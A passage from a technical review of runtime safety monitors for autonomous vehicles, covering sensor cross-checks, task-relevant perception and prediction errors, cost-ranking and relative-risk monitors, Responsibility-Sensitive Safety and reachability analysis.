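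Antonante and colleagues also derived a statistical limit on the average number of wrong labels. For m samples, N failure modes and confidence 1 − δ, the limit is the observed average plus N√(ln(2/δ)/2m). It was less than one wrong label for most methods. The formula requires independent samples from the same conditions as future driving, but the samples were taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten staged scenarios, so they do not meet that requirement.

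In another scenario that the monitor had not been trained on, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the factor graph identified a camera miss 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 meters per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Across ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but ten versions of one scene provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

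The alarm also stopped for a few meters as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it, so every test passed. If the radar had still covered the deer, the camera and lidar would have wrongly agreed that nothing was there, and the smallest explanation of the conflict would have been a radar fault.

Diagnosis was fast enough. The factor graph took about 0.8 milliseconds per diagnosis, and the version for two time steps took 2.5 milliseconds according to the paper's table but 3.8 according to its text. One deeper graph network took 20 to 25 milliseconds.

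### How often sensors miss the same object

The value of all these comparisons depends on how often sensors fail together. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labeled objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

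| Distance | Only one detector missed it | Both missed it | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Comparing the detectors could reveal a miss for the 31.0% of objects that only one of them detected, but not for the 31.2% that both missed. Shared misses were about one and a half times as common as they would be if the detectors missed objects independently. Distance explains part of this excess, since far objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but the excess remains within every distance band. It is proportionally largest within 10 meters, where a miss leaves the least time to react.

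These rates overstate the danger because they are for individual frames, many of the objects were far away, and a detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one enough, which is hard to achieve for something as small as a traffic cone. Still, a monitor that assumes misses are independent would be too confident on these data.

Cao and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fixed reliability ranking like the one in the Apollo experiment. When only one detector found a truck, it was the lidar detector in 89% of cases. When only one found a traffic cone, it was the camera detector in 54%. A rule that always trusts lidar over camera would be wrong about more than half of those cones. Prior probabilities that depend on the object and its distance should work better.

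Sensors can also disagree when both detectors are working correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidar and radar, including calibration that drifts with vibration or age and data that arrive late. If the lidar data are 0.1 seconds late and an object is closing at 10 meters per second, its position is off by 1 meter, too little to fail a 2.5-meter position test. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the 3-meter error would fail the test, but the monitor would wrongly identify a detector as faulty unless engineers had included timing as a failure mode.

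Possenti and colleagues warn that combined faults, such as an unstable lidar scanner in fog, can resemble ordinary variation in the scene and so fail to trigger a monitor's thresholds. They released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data and labels each affected frame. It processes each sensor's data separately, so a researcher who wants fog to affect the camera and lidar together would have to coordinate the two effects.

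### Checks over time and against raw lidar

A monitor can also compare an output with earlier outputs from the same module. *Model assertions* are logical constraints on a module's output, and *temporal logic* is a formal language for rules that span several moments. Antonante and colleagues cite one such rule: if a detector labels an object a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it should keep that label with probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames.

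If this rule covered every class, the first label change in the Tempe crash, 5.2 seconds before impact, could have violated it, provided that Uber's software was confident in its first label. The rule carries the same risk of needless alarms as counting label changes, and it would miss objects that the detector never reported or consistently misclassified.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines a lidar check and a motion check on the perception system's list of objects. The lidar check, which uses no neural network, divides the area around the car into a grid and marks the cells that contain laser returns from obstacles. A listed object with no marked cells beneath it may not exist, and a marked cell that no listed object covers may be a missed obstacle. The motion check predicts each object's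 next position from its speed and heading, and flags impossible jumps, accelerations or turns.

The checks were tested mainly in the CARLA simulator by adding errors to a correct list of objects. The table gives the approximate size at which each check began to detect errors reliably, with grid cells half a meter wide.

| Error added | Lidar grid | Motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error | 0.7 m | Cannot detect |
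| Brief position error | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Lasting speed error | Cannot detect | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Cannot detect | 2 m/s |

The lidar grid and the motion history complement each other. If perception places a car a meter too far away in every frame, the car still appears to move smoothly, so only the grid can reveal the error. Wrong speeds show up only in the motion history, because the grid contains no speeds. Buerkle and colleagues consider a speed error of about 3 meters per second critical, but the monitor detects a lasting error only if it is twice that large.

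The lidar check took 18 milliseconds and the motion check took 13 on a low-power Intel Atom processor, a type that could meet automotive safety requirements. The lidar check raised no false alarms with up to about 0.3 meters of position noise, and the motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 5 per 1,000. If that rate applies to each object at each time step, a car tracking 30 objects ten times a second could have up to 1.5 false alarms a second, so the alarms would need some filtering.

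The added errors were also independent of the lidar data. In a real car, the main perception system often uses the same lidar as the check. If a dark or wet object returns too few laser points, it may be missing from both the list and the grid.

### Diagnosis with fewer sensors

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) cites the expense of redundant sensors as a drawback of diagnostic graphs. Its method predicts how a set of tests on one camera would turn out under each possible fault, such as a damaged lens or a scene with too little detail. It then uses the actual results to update the probability of each fault. If the results are ambiguous, it chooses a movement that should make the faults easier to tell apart.

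In a simulation of a spacecraft near an asteroid, all the methods compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose the spacecraft's movements also identified mild ones. The method assumes one fault at a time, so it would not resolve a combination of faults. A car has much less freedom to move to diagnose a fault, though slowing down might provide some of the same information.

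Other researchers have extended diagnosis beyond perception. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes perception, planning and tracking modules with *contracts*, which state what each module guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. In an example with a vehicle called Alice, the combined contract has 212 guarantees, and the violated ones help to locate the fault. Engineers have to write these guarantees, just as they have to design a diagnostic graph. *SDVDiag* (2025) instead builds graphs of dependencies between connected-vehicle services from data recorded while the services run. This reduces the manual work, but knowing that one service depends on another doesn't establish whether an obstacle list is correct.

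### When one network fuses the sensors early

Apollo's separate detectors made its pairwise tests possible. Many newer networks merge camera, lidar and radar features before detecting anything, so there may be only one list of objects. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. Masking the problem helps the car at the time, but the fault may go unnoticed until the remaining sensors also perform poorly.

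Engineers could run a small detector for each sensor and compare its detections with those of the fused network. This requires extra computation, and many disagreements would be harmless. The fused network may correctly detect a pedestrian from a faint shape in the image and three laser returns, although neither would be enough for a single-sensor detector. If every disagreement raised an alarm, correct detections like this one would be reported as failures.

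Buerkle and colleagues' lidar grid avoids that problem because it needs only the network's final list of objects, regardless of how the network produced it. However, the grid would still use the same lidar as the network it checks.

A monitor could also compare the features from each sensor before the network merges them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a large mismatch between camera and radar features does not show which sensor is at fault. It proposes an optional tie-breaker, which predicts the current scene from earlier fused features and the car's own motion. If the camera features differ from the prediction much more than the radar features do, the camera is more likely to be at fault. This could identify the faulty sensor when the fault is sudden, but a gradual fault may already have affected the earlier features. Real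 changes in the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, also differ from the prediction.

A useful experiment would run all three approaches on the same early-fusion network, with some faults that affect one sensor and others that affect several at once. It would also need ordinary drives to count false alarms, and runs without a monitor, since fusion may already compensate for many of the single-sensor faults that are easiest to detect.

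## Errors that change the outcome of the drive

Comparing sensors can reveal that the camera detector missed a parked truck, but not whether the miss matters. An error is *task-relevant* when it makes the ego vehicle's plan more dangerous. A monitor that only had to catch task-relevant errors could ignore most perception and prediction errors.

### How many errors matter

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake for each object that a perception system missed. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at v meters per second on an object R meters ahead, and the brakes act after t seconds. If the object's speed is constant, the required deceleration is:

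a = v² / (2(R − vt))

If a self-driving car is closing at 8 meters per second on a car it has missed and brakes after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs a gentle deceleration of 0.7 meters per second squared to avoid a collision when the missed car is 50 meters ahead. At 10 meters, it needs 4.2 meters per second squared, just over the limit of 4 at which Kaul and colleagues count a miss as critical.

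Perception can also report an object that does not exist. To score these phantoms, Kaul and colleagues multiplied the average needless braking by how long the phantom lasted. A phantom that called for mild braking over 24 frames therefore scored worse than one that called for hard braking over three.

Across three perception systems and recorded drives from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical limits. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the calculation ignores lanes and includes any object that could physically reach the ego vehicle. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 meters to the side. The calculation requires labeled data, so it can sort errors after a drive but cannot run on the car.

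### Small errors with large effects

The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) consider a planner that gives each action a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An error affects the choice only by changing the difference in expected utility between the best action and the other actions. Li and Yang call that part of an error *planning-critical* and the rest *planning-invariant*.

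In one example, a car 2 meters wide drives down the middle of a 6-meter road, and a traffic cone stands 2 to 3 meters to the left of the car's center. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it doesn't. Braking hard always has a utility of −5. With the cone in its true position, driving on is better by 5. If perception places the cone 2 meters too far to the right, the estimated utility of driving on drops to −10 and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. An error of 5 meters would be harmless, because it would place the cone near the opposite edge of the road, where driving on is again better by 5.

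Distance from the car is also an unreliable guide to how much a missed detection matters. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the perception output of a car that was traveling at 14 meters per second and needed about 30 meters to stop. Their measure rated a miss at 30 meters as the worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 meters even if it had detected it. Detecting the obstacle at 20 meters would still have reduced the impact speed, so the ranking might change if the planner's utility gave more weight to that speed.

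Standard accuracy scores do not measure whether an error changes the outcome of the drive. The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, and it gives an object behind the car the same weight as one in front. When Li and Yang trained a lidar detector for 15 passes through the data, this score tended to keep rising, but two planner-based scores hardly improved after the seventh pass. Ten human drivers compared pairs of scenes whose errors were ranked differently by the detection score and Li and Yang's measure, and they agreed with Li and Yang's measure 82% of the time. The measure's results apply only to the planner used to calculate them, so a company that changes its planner has to score its detectors again.

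### High scores and a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the most accurate perception output that would still make a planner break a driving rule. They tested two planners in five scenarios built in the CARLA simulator, and the search had three steps:

1. Delete one other vehicle from the perception output for the whole run, and keep the cases that end in a collision.
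2. Shorten the deletion until it only just causes the collision.
3. Randomly restore some detections and add small position and heading errors. Keep a change only if the accuracy score rises and the planner still fails.

In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390, combined with position errors averaging 6 centimeters, was enough to change the outcome of the drive. The nuScenes detection score with these errors was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Most of the outputs found to change the outcome scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong camera-lidar detector, achieved on real nuScenes scenes. The score is an average over the whole run, but the errors were concentrated in the moments when the ego vehicle was close to another vehicle.

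Nobody knows how often such errors occur on real roads. The ones found were fairly isolated, since small random changes to the perception output usually removed the collision. Sadeghi and colleagues had also tuned the system beforehand until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. But by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles, 100 runs without a collision only rule out a collision rate above about 3%, and a rate of 3% would be far too high for a car.

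Better detection can lead to a worse decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared the same detector at two image resolutions on nuScenes. Among frames where the higher resolution changed both detection accuracy and decision quality, one improved while the other worsened in 32.6% of frames with a braking controller and 50.6% with a learned planner. For the learned planner, accuracy gains therefore predicted better decisions no more reliably than chance.

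### Ranking costs instead of positions

Researchers usually score predictions by *average displacement error*, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran three learned predictors with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and found almost no link between this error and collisions, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.12 in the wrong direction. Their alternative score rewards varied predictions in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes. Its correlation with overall driving quality was 0.18 to 0.27, which is better but still weak.

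These scores all come after the drive. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced a runtime monitor based on the same idea, and a team with several of the same members extended it to perception in 2023. Suppose the prediction module expects a car in the next lane to go straight. If the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane, the prediction was wrong and the plan is now more dangerous. If it turns away, the prediction was just as wrong in meters, but the plan is safer than before. The monitor separates the two cases by comparing costs, where a *cost* is a number that the planner calculates and that should rise with danger:

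1. For each nearby road user, the monitor takes M futures sampled from the predictor and calculates the cost of each at every coming time step.
2. When a time step arrives, it calculates the observed cost from everyone's current position and speed.
3. It sorts the M predicted costs and raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as all but the top n.

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. The monitor has only M samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the observed cost falls. Let X be the number of samples that land in the top share p. The two error rates then have these limits, where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M:

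- false-positive rate ≤ P(X ≤ n) = the sum of C(M, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to n
- false-negative rate ≤ P(X > n) = the same sum for i from n + 1 to M

With p = 0.1, M = 20 and n = 4, an average of two of the 20 samples land in the top tenth. The monitor can miss an anomaly only if at least five do, so the limit on false negatives is the probability of that, about 0.04. The limit on false positives is the probability that at most four do, about 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. The two limits always add up to 1, because every set of samples has either at most n in the top share or more than n. Choosing n = 0 lowers the false-positive limit to 0.12 but raises the false-negative limit to 0.88.

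The real error rates can both be low because each limit applies to the worst case, where the observed cost is right at the edge of the top tenth. The table gives the chance of an alarm for other observed costs, again with M = 20 and n = 4.

| Share of predicted costs above the observed one | Anomaly at p = 0.1 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 0.6% |
| 30% | No | 24% |
| 20% | No | 63% |
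| 10% | Borderline | 96% |
| 5% | Yes | 99.7% |

An observed cost in the middle of the predicted range almost never triggers the monitor. However, the limits apply to one road user at one time step, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of road users and time steps. The limits also cover only sampling error. A cost can be in the top tenth of the predicted costs and still be safe.

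### Results for predictions

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 nuPlan driving scenarios, using the predictor Trajectron++. They inspected plots of 2,568 short prediction periods and labeled 3.5% of the periods as harmful mispredictions, without looking at the costs. The table gives each method's AUROC and its error rates at its best threshold.

| Method | AUROC | False positives | Missed failures |
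|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ranking | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Statistical test for rising cost | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability analysis | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed position | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood method checks only how improbable a road user's actual position was under the prediction, so it raises alarms for harmless surprises as well. Its low score is good evidence for task relevance. The statistical test, which uses the same costs as the ranking, did nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from using costs at all. (Reachability analysis checks whether a collision is possible if other drivers behave as badly as they can.)

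Because harmful mispredictions were rare, false alarms still outnumbered correct ones. At the monitor's best threshold, alarms would go off for about 83 of the roughly 90 failures and for about 208 harmless periods, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be correct.

Farid and colleagues also set the threshold from the formulas alone, without any data, and defined an anomaly as a cost in the top 5%. With the false-positive limit at 5%, the measured false-positive rate was 3.4%, but the monitor missed 28.8% of failures. With the false-negative limit at 5%, it missed 13.9%, nearly three times the limit. The excess came from the definition of an anomaly, not from an error in the mathematics. The people labeling the data counted many cases outside the top 5% as harmful, and the best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%. An engineer who wants a guarantee about harm needs some labeled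 data to choose the percentage of costs that count as anomalies.

A second experiment used the monitor to pick out interesting moments from 375 nuPlan and 152 nuScenes recordings of human driving, none of which contained a collision. The likelihood method flagged 58.5% of the prediction periods, while the cost-ranking monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on the threshold. In one case the cost-ranking monitor flagged, a pedestrian at a crosswalk moved quickly toward the car after the predictor had predicted that the pedestrian would stand still. The recordings had no failure labels, so the percentages measure how selective each method was, not how accurate.

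The monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reuses samples and costs that the planner already uses. Its main weakness is vague predictions. If the predictor spreads its samples over a wide range of futures, some of them will have high costs, so a dangerous outcome does not rank as unusual. Several of the missed failures were of this kind.

### Comparing the perceived scene with a corrected one

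Ranking costs does not help when perception misses a car, because that car adds nothing to either the predicted or the observed cost. In their 2023 study of perception failures, Antonante and colleagues therefore compare the *perceived scene*, which the planner used, with a *plausible scene*, a corrected version built after another monitor has detected and identified a fault. If the radar detected a car that the camera missed, and the diagnosis is that the camera was wrong, the plausible scene includes the car.

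The monitor keeps the ego vehicle's plan fixed and samples possible futures for both scenes. Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the plausible one. The *relative scenario risk* is:

R(p) = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

Here θ is chosen so that a fraction p of the perceived scene's futures have a cost of at most θ. With p = 0.95, R is the probability that the corrected scene's cost exceeds the 95th percentile of the perceived scene's costs.

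Unlike a fixed danger limit, a relative measure can distinguish the effect of a perception error from the danger already in the scene. Suppose perception correctly detects a car cutting in front of the ego vehicle but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. Because the scene is dangerous, a fixed limit would trigger an alarm about the cyclist error. The relative risk stays low because correcting the cyclist's speed hardly changes the cost.

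The monitor samples A and B separately, so it doesn't know how they depend on each other, but it can still calculate a lower limit. Let v be the share of the plausible scene's futures with costs at or below θ. The chance that both A and B are at or below θ cannot exceed the smaller of p and v. Dividing by p and subtracting from 1 gives:

R(p) ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p

(The matching upper limit is 1 − max(p + v − 1, 0) / p.) Both θ and v come from samples, and with n samples and confidence 1 − α, each estimated distribution can be off by up to:

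ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, ε is about 0.039. To account for this, the monitor reads θ at the share p + ε instead of p and also adds ε to v.

Suppose p = 0.95 and the monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 0.9. θ is then about the 98.9th percentile of the perceived scene's sampled costs. If 2% of the plausible scene's costs are at or below θ, v is 0.059 and the lower limit is 0.94, so the monitor raises an alarm. If 10% are, the lower limit is 0.85 and it does not. The monitor therefore reacts only when nearly every future in the plausible scene is worse than nearly every future in the perceived one.

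### Results for perception

Antonante and colleagues built 100 nuPlan scenarios with perception failures. In 35, perception missed an object, and in 30 it reported one that did not exist. In another 30 it got a heading, speed, size or traffic-light state wrong, and in 5 the ego vehicle misjudged its own position. They counted a scenario as high-risk if it ended in a collision, as 24 did. The table includes *F1*, which combines precision and recall into a single score that is low if either is low. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

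| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Relative risk, p = 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Collision probability | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Reachability analysis | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Alarm in every scenario | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The best version caught 22 of the 24 collisions and raised 5 false alarms in the other 76 scenarios. Its F1 score is twice that of the better baseline, but neither baseline did much better than an alarm that always sounds, so the absolute results are more impressive than the comparison. With only 24 collisions, though, the true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%.

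The first alarm came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, with a median of 3.03 seconds. Reachability analysis averaged 7.10 seconds, but it did so by raising alarms almost everywhere, so a longer warning does not always mean a better monitor. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 4 meters. Sampling possible futures took about three-quarters of that time, so a faster predictor would shorten the delay.

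The guarantee has a problem at the best setting. With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.039, the monitor has to read θ at a share of 1.029, but a cost can't be higher than more than 100% of the samples. Applied literally, the method then always gives a lower limit of zero, so the alarm can never sound. The reported alarms presumably come from code that uses the highest sampled cost instead, which is reasonable but not covered by the theorem. Avoiding the problem would take about 15,000 samples per scene. At p = 0.95, the theorem does apply with 1,000 samples, and F1 is 0.79.

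### What the relative risk depends on

Antonante and colleagues gave their monitor the correct fault diagnosis in every scenario. A real car would have to diagnose faults itself, and in the Apollo experiment the best diagnostic method missed about a third of the faulty outputs. If that rate carried over and the misses were unrelated to risk, the monitor would catch about 62% of dangerous failures instead of 92%.

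The plausible scene also has to include what is really there. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues created it by adding a little random noise to the simulator's true scene, typically 0.2 meters in position and 0.1 meters per second in speed. The Apollo diagnosis, by comparison, counted a position as wrong only if it was off by more than 2.5 meters. Correcting a scene from real sensor data would be much harder, and if every sensor missed a pedestrian, the corrected scene would lack the pedestrian too. They left this correction to future work, so their results are best read as an estimate of how well the risk calculation works when every earlier step has gone right.

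Finally, both monitors need a cost that reflects danger. Several of the five false alarms involved road users who came close to the ego vehicle without hitting it, which is somewhat reassuring, but the formulas are less so. As printed in Farid and colleagues' appendix, the distance cost is highest for a car 50 meters away that moves at the same velocity as the ego vehicle. It is almost zero for a stationary car 10 meters ahead of an ego vehicle traveling at 10 meters per second. This may be a misprint, since the monitor did well in tests, but anyone who reuses the cost should first check it on simple cases like these.

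### Asking the planner where to look

Some later work tries to build task relevance into the detection score. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of average precision that counts only visible objects with a significant effect on motion planning. It also measures position errors at an object's corners rather than its center. A detector can place the center of a slightly angled truck correctly but get the angle wrong, and so miss that one corner extends into the ego vehicle's lane. A center-based score would not penalize that error.

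End-to-end models don't always produce a list of objects or a cost for each future, so neither monitor applies to them directly, and adapted versions of both performed weakly in 2026. Some evidence suggests that task relevance matters for these models too. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used simple linear models to read predictions about other vehicles from a driving model's internal numbers. The planned path sometimes stayed close to the recorded one even when those predictions were imperfect.

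Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner during the drive to find where a missed object would change the car's action. A fast, low-resolution detector produces a rough list of objects, and the planner, a braking controller, chooses between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. The system then adds a hypothetical object at many points on the road, one at a time, and notes where the choice would change. It runs a high-resolution detector only on those parts of the image and on the detected objects that the current choice depends on. It repeats this until there is nothing new to check.

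Unlike the relative scenario risk, this method does not need a known fault or a corrected scene. Using about a quarter of the pixels, it chose the same action as a full high-resolution pass in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames on three collections of recorded drives. That is close to the best one could expect, because the full pass itself chose the same action in only 98.7% to 99.2% of frames when the image shifted by one pixel.

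Pham and colleagues prove that the two actions always match for certain simple planners if the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one and the crops cover every place that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and the system does not check them as it drives. The method also cannot find objects that its high-resolution detector would miss. It found 41% of the objects that required braking and that the fast detector had missed on nuScenes, 51% on Argoverse 2 and 75% on the third collection. The full high-resolution pass missed most of the rest as well.

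## Checking a planned path before it is driven

A planner can receive a correct scene and still choose a bad path. In 2025, Waymo's cars began to yield to stopped school buses, but their planners then had them drive on. A planned path fails if it leads to a collision or breaks a traffic rule. It also fails if it is safe for now but leaves the car with no good way to continue. For example, suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph), 15 meters behind a stopped truck and with traffic on both sides. It has not hit anything yet, but even if it brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared, it needs 25 meters to stop. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore counts a state as unsafe once failure has become inevitable.

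A plan gives the car's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds, so a monitor can check it before the car follows it. Traffic rules are often the easiest thing to check. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, and *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that turns such rules into monitors. The monitors report whether a plan obeys a rule and by what margin. If the speed limit is 11 meters per second, a plan that peaks at 10.4 obeys it with a margin of 0.6, and one that peaks at 12 breaks it with a margin of −1. A monitor can check a rule about the next five seconds immediately if the plan covers them, while a monitor of actual driving has to wait for the data.

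### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Collisions are harder to rule out because other drivers contribute to them. A car boxed in on a highway cannot avoid a neighbor that swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore sets a more modest goal, that the car should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), was developed at the company Mobileye. RSS defines mathematically such common-sense rules as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

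The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance between them is:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. (If the result is negative, d is zero.)

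*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the model, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for a, b and B. If both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, the distance is 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0, or about 34 meters. The table shows how much the distance depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
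| Example values | 34 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 57 m |
| Response time of 0.35 seconds, own braking of 6 m/s² | 18 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 59 m |

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tests three driver reaction times, and one second is the middle one. The values in the third row come from a driver model based on UN Regulation No. 157, which *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes.

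A monitor can compare the planned gap with d. Once the actual gap is too small, the car must respond within ρ seconds by braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing their stopping points is enough. The car applies this check to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit.

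The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Raising B makes the guarantee more reliable but lengthens the gap, and at the extreme the car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which seems right because the choice is partly about how much risk and delay the public will accept. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run outside the car.

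### Every position another car could reach

*Reachability analysis* computes all the positions that another road user could occupy at each moment, given limits on how it can move. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) treats a plan as safe if the space the ego vehicle will occupy never overlaps with the space others could occupy. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

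*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) computes these sets by applying the other vehicle's largest and smallest possible inputs at each time step, then enlarging the result to account for the size of the vehicles. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second and can brake at up to 8 meters per second squared or accelerate at up to 2. After t seconds, it has moved between 20t − 4t² and 20t + t² meters, except that the lower limit stays at 25 meters after 2.5 seconds, when a car braking at the maximum rate would have stopped.

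| Seconds ahead | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m | 21 m | 5 m |
| 2 | 24 m | 44 m | 20 m |
| 3 | 25 m | 69 m | 44 m |
| 5 | 25 m | 125 m | 100 m |

The car could also change lanes. If it can accelerate sideways at 2 meters per second squared, it can move 4 meters sideways in two seconds, which is more than the width of a typical lane. An ego vehicle driving beside it at the same speed will travel 40 meters in that time and still be within the area the other car could reach, so even a plan to stay in its own lane would fail the check.

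To avoid this, researchers usually assume that other drivers obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes the full set and then removes behavior that breaks traffic rules, which leaves more room for a safe path. In the example, a speed limit of 22 meters per second would shorten the five-second range from 100 to 84 meters, and a rule against cutting in would keep the other car out of the ego vehicle's lane. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting standard *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else drives lawfully.

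The car also needs a fallback when a plan fails the check. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan has a short intended part followed by a *fail-safe* part that brings the car to a safe state. The car drives the intended part only if neither part enters any reachable set. Otherwise the planner looks for another path, and if it finds none, the car follows the fail-safe path verified in the previous step. A car that starts with a verified fail-safe path therefore always has one. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this kind of check on driving decisions made by a large language model.

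The fail-safe part also determines how far ahead the check has to look. Braking from 20 meters per second at 8 meters per second squared takes 2.5 seconds, by which time the other car's range is about 31 meters. Braking at 4 meters per second squared takes 5 seconds, and the range grows to 100 meters. Planning for a gentler emergency stop therefore makes the car more cautious in ordinary driving.

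Rigid safety margins can stop a car from making progress. The 2026 paper *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* tested learned driving policies with and without safety filters that constrain each action. Without filters, the policies violated safety limits in up to 15.5% of cases. With rigid filters, they succeeded less than 13% of the time because they got stuck in a "conservative deadlock". Any check that rejects nearly every useful action can cause the same problem, including checks that use reachable sets, which these filters do not.

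*Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead trains a network to predict a small area that still contains the other vehicle's real future path. This should make the car less cautious, but the predicted area covers where drivers usually go rather than everywhere they could go.

Computing time has been another obstacle. Pek wrote that existing methods were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per check. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with coarse, overly large sets and refine them if time permits. On a busy street, the car is then more cautious but still gets an answer in time.

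### REDOUBT: unfamiliar scenes and uncertain plans

RSS and reachability analysis both need explicit positions and speeds, which an end-to-end model may not provide. *Centaur* (2025) also points out that fallback layers for such models require considerable manual engineering and do not improve with more data. Some researchers therefore train the monitor as well as the driving model.

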